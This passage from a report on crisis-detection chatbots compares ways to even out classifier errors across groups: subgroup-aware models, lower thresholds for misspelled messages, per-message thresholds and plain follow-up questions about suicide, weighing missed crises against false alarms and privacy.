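| Groups compared by | One model without adjustments | Separate model per group | Subgroup-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.73 | 2.80 | 1.77 |
| Sex | 1.06 | 2.22 | 1.10 |
| Race | 2.70 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
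| Body mass index | 2.43 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Health insurance | 1.83 | 3.44 | 1.41 |
| Urban or rural area | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.09 |

The subgroup-aware model had the smallest gap in four of the six comparisons, and in 13 of 18 when AUC and precision are also counted. The biggest improvement over the single model was for race, where the ratio fell from 2.70 to 1.60.

Making performance more even across groups barely changed overall accuracy. With groups defined by race, the AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.885 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.887 for a similar model without the group weights. But in every version, the top 5% of risk scores included only about 39% of real cases, so equal performance across groups would still leave most people at risk outside the top 5%.

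The separate models did surprisingly badly. For Hispanic respondents, the separate model's AUC was 0.33 lower than the subgroup-aware model's. The survey included almost 77,000 Hispanic adults, which should be plenty of data for such a simple model, so something else may have gone wrong. The single model is a better comparison for the subgroup-aware model.

The table also doesn't show whether reweighting helps. All three models used the same kind of weights, so the gains over the single model came from the group adjustments. Those adjustments require the person's group at the time of prediction. A survey that collects race and age already has this information, but a chatbot would have to ask for it or guess.

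### Lowering the threshold for some messages

A company can also keep the same classifier and lower the threshold for messages that it tends to score too low. Suppose, purely for illustration, that crisis messages average 0.80 in standard spelling and 0.65 when misspelled, that other messages average 0.20 in either spelling, and that scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.15.

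If scores are normally distributed, about 37% of misspelled messages fall below a threshold of 0.60, which is (0.60 − 0.65) ÷ 0.15 = −0.33 standard deviations from their average score.

| Threshold | Missed, standard spelling | Missed, misspelled | Other messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 0.45 | 1% | 9% | 4.8% |

Using a threshold of 0.45 for misspelled messages and 0.60 for the rest would give both groups a miss rate of 9%. But among 100,000 misspelled messages, 100 of them real crises, the lower threshold would catch about 28 more crises and wrongly flag about 4,400 more messages. That is nearly 160 extra false alarms for each extra crisis detected, which may be acceptable for a banner but not for an alert to a relative.

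The number of false alarms from a lower threshold depends on how misspelling affects the scores of ordinary messages. If misspelling lowered those scores by 0.15 as well, from 0.20 to 0.05, a threshold of 0.45 would wrongly flag only 0.4% of misspelled ordinary messages. The lower threshold would then remove the gap without adding false alarms. A company therefore needs to check how misspelling affects the scores of both crisis and ordinary messages before changing the threshold.

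Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier that gave harmless French messages a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83. With the same threshold for both languages, it missed more hate in French and flagged more harmless messages in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out the errors, but the classifier would still work poorly in both languages because it could barely distinguish hateful messages from harmless ones.

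Better training avoids the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. If it raised the average score of misspelled crisis messages from 0.65 to 0.75 without changing other scores, the miss rate for those messages at a threshold of 0.60 would fall from 37% to 16%, with no extra false alarms.

Some people will object that group thresholds treat users unequally. Two people could send the same message and only one would see a banner, because the system classified that person as dyslexic or Black. The extra false alarms would also fall on the group the company wants to help. But a single threshold treats users unequally too if it misses 9% of crises in one group and 37% in another.

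The privacy objection is harder to answer. Applying a separate threshold to dyslexic users requires recording or inferring who is dyslexic, which carries the privacy risks described earlier. A wrong inference also gives the person the wrong threshold. Afrose and colleagues warn that risk estimates for particular groups could be misused to restrict access to care, and that publishing them can add to stigma.

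A company can avoid some of this by setting the threshold for each message instead of each person. Software could calculate the share of misspelled words, lower the threshold gradually as that share rises, and then discard the figure. This would also help people who misspell words because they are upset or exhausted. It wouldn't help with real-word errors, which a spell-checker doesn't count, and it would work poorly for dialect because it would treat correct AAE as misspelled English.

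Lowering the threshold for everyone is simpler still. In the example, a threshold of 0.45 for all messages would reduce the gap in miss rates from 28 points to 8 without guessing anything about the user. More people would see a banner they don't need, but the burden wouldn't fall on one group.

### Asking a plain question when the system is unsure

When a message is unclear, the chatbot can ask what the user means. If someone writes "i am now safe" after describing an overdose, it could reply, "Do you mean you are safe, or not safe?" If someone writes only "im so tird", it could ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

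Asking a yes-or-no question about suicide should help users whose writing is hard for the system to classify, because they can answer in one word. With buttons, they wouldn't have to spell anything. The question has to be short and in the user's language, and the classifier must process the answer together with the question, because "yes" can't be interpreted on its own.

In the threshold example, the system could show a banner for scores above 0.60 and ask a question for scores between 0.45 and 0.60. About 28 of every 100 misspelled crisis messages fall in that range. If 80% of their senders answered clearly, the miss rate would drop from 37% to about 15%. Around 4,400 of every 100,000 ordinary messages would lead to an unnecessary question, but not to a banner or an alert unless the sender's answer suggested a risk.

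The evidence that follow-up questions would help is indirect. In the Indian maternity study by Khullar and colleagues, models labelled 19.4% of emergencies in romanised messages too vague to judge. If a follow-up question had settled all of these correctly, the share of emergencies recognised would have risen from about 65% to 85%. A quarter of the non-emergency messages would also have prompted a question. Follow-up questions could not have helped with the remaining 15% of emergencies, which the models had confidently classified as non-emergencies.

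Evidence from helplines also offers some support for asking about suicide directly, as their operators often do. Ma and colleagues cite research in which callers were less distressed and less suicidal by the end of a call. That result doesn't isolate the effect of a single question, and a trained operator can respond to hesitation or tone of voice, which a text chatbot can't.

People may also say no because they are ashamed, afraid of what will happen or tired of questions. Ma and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no suicide-risk questionnaire accurate enough to use on its own. The chatbot should therefore not disregard earlier warning signs when a user says no, and it can include a helpline number with the question so that the user can get help without answering.
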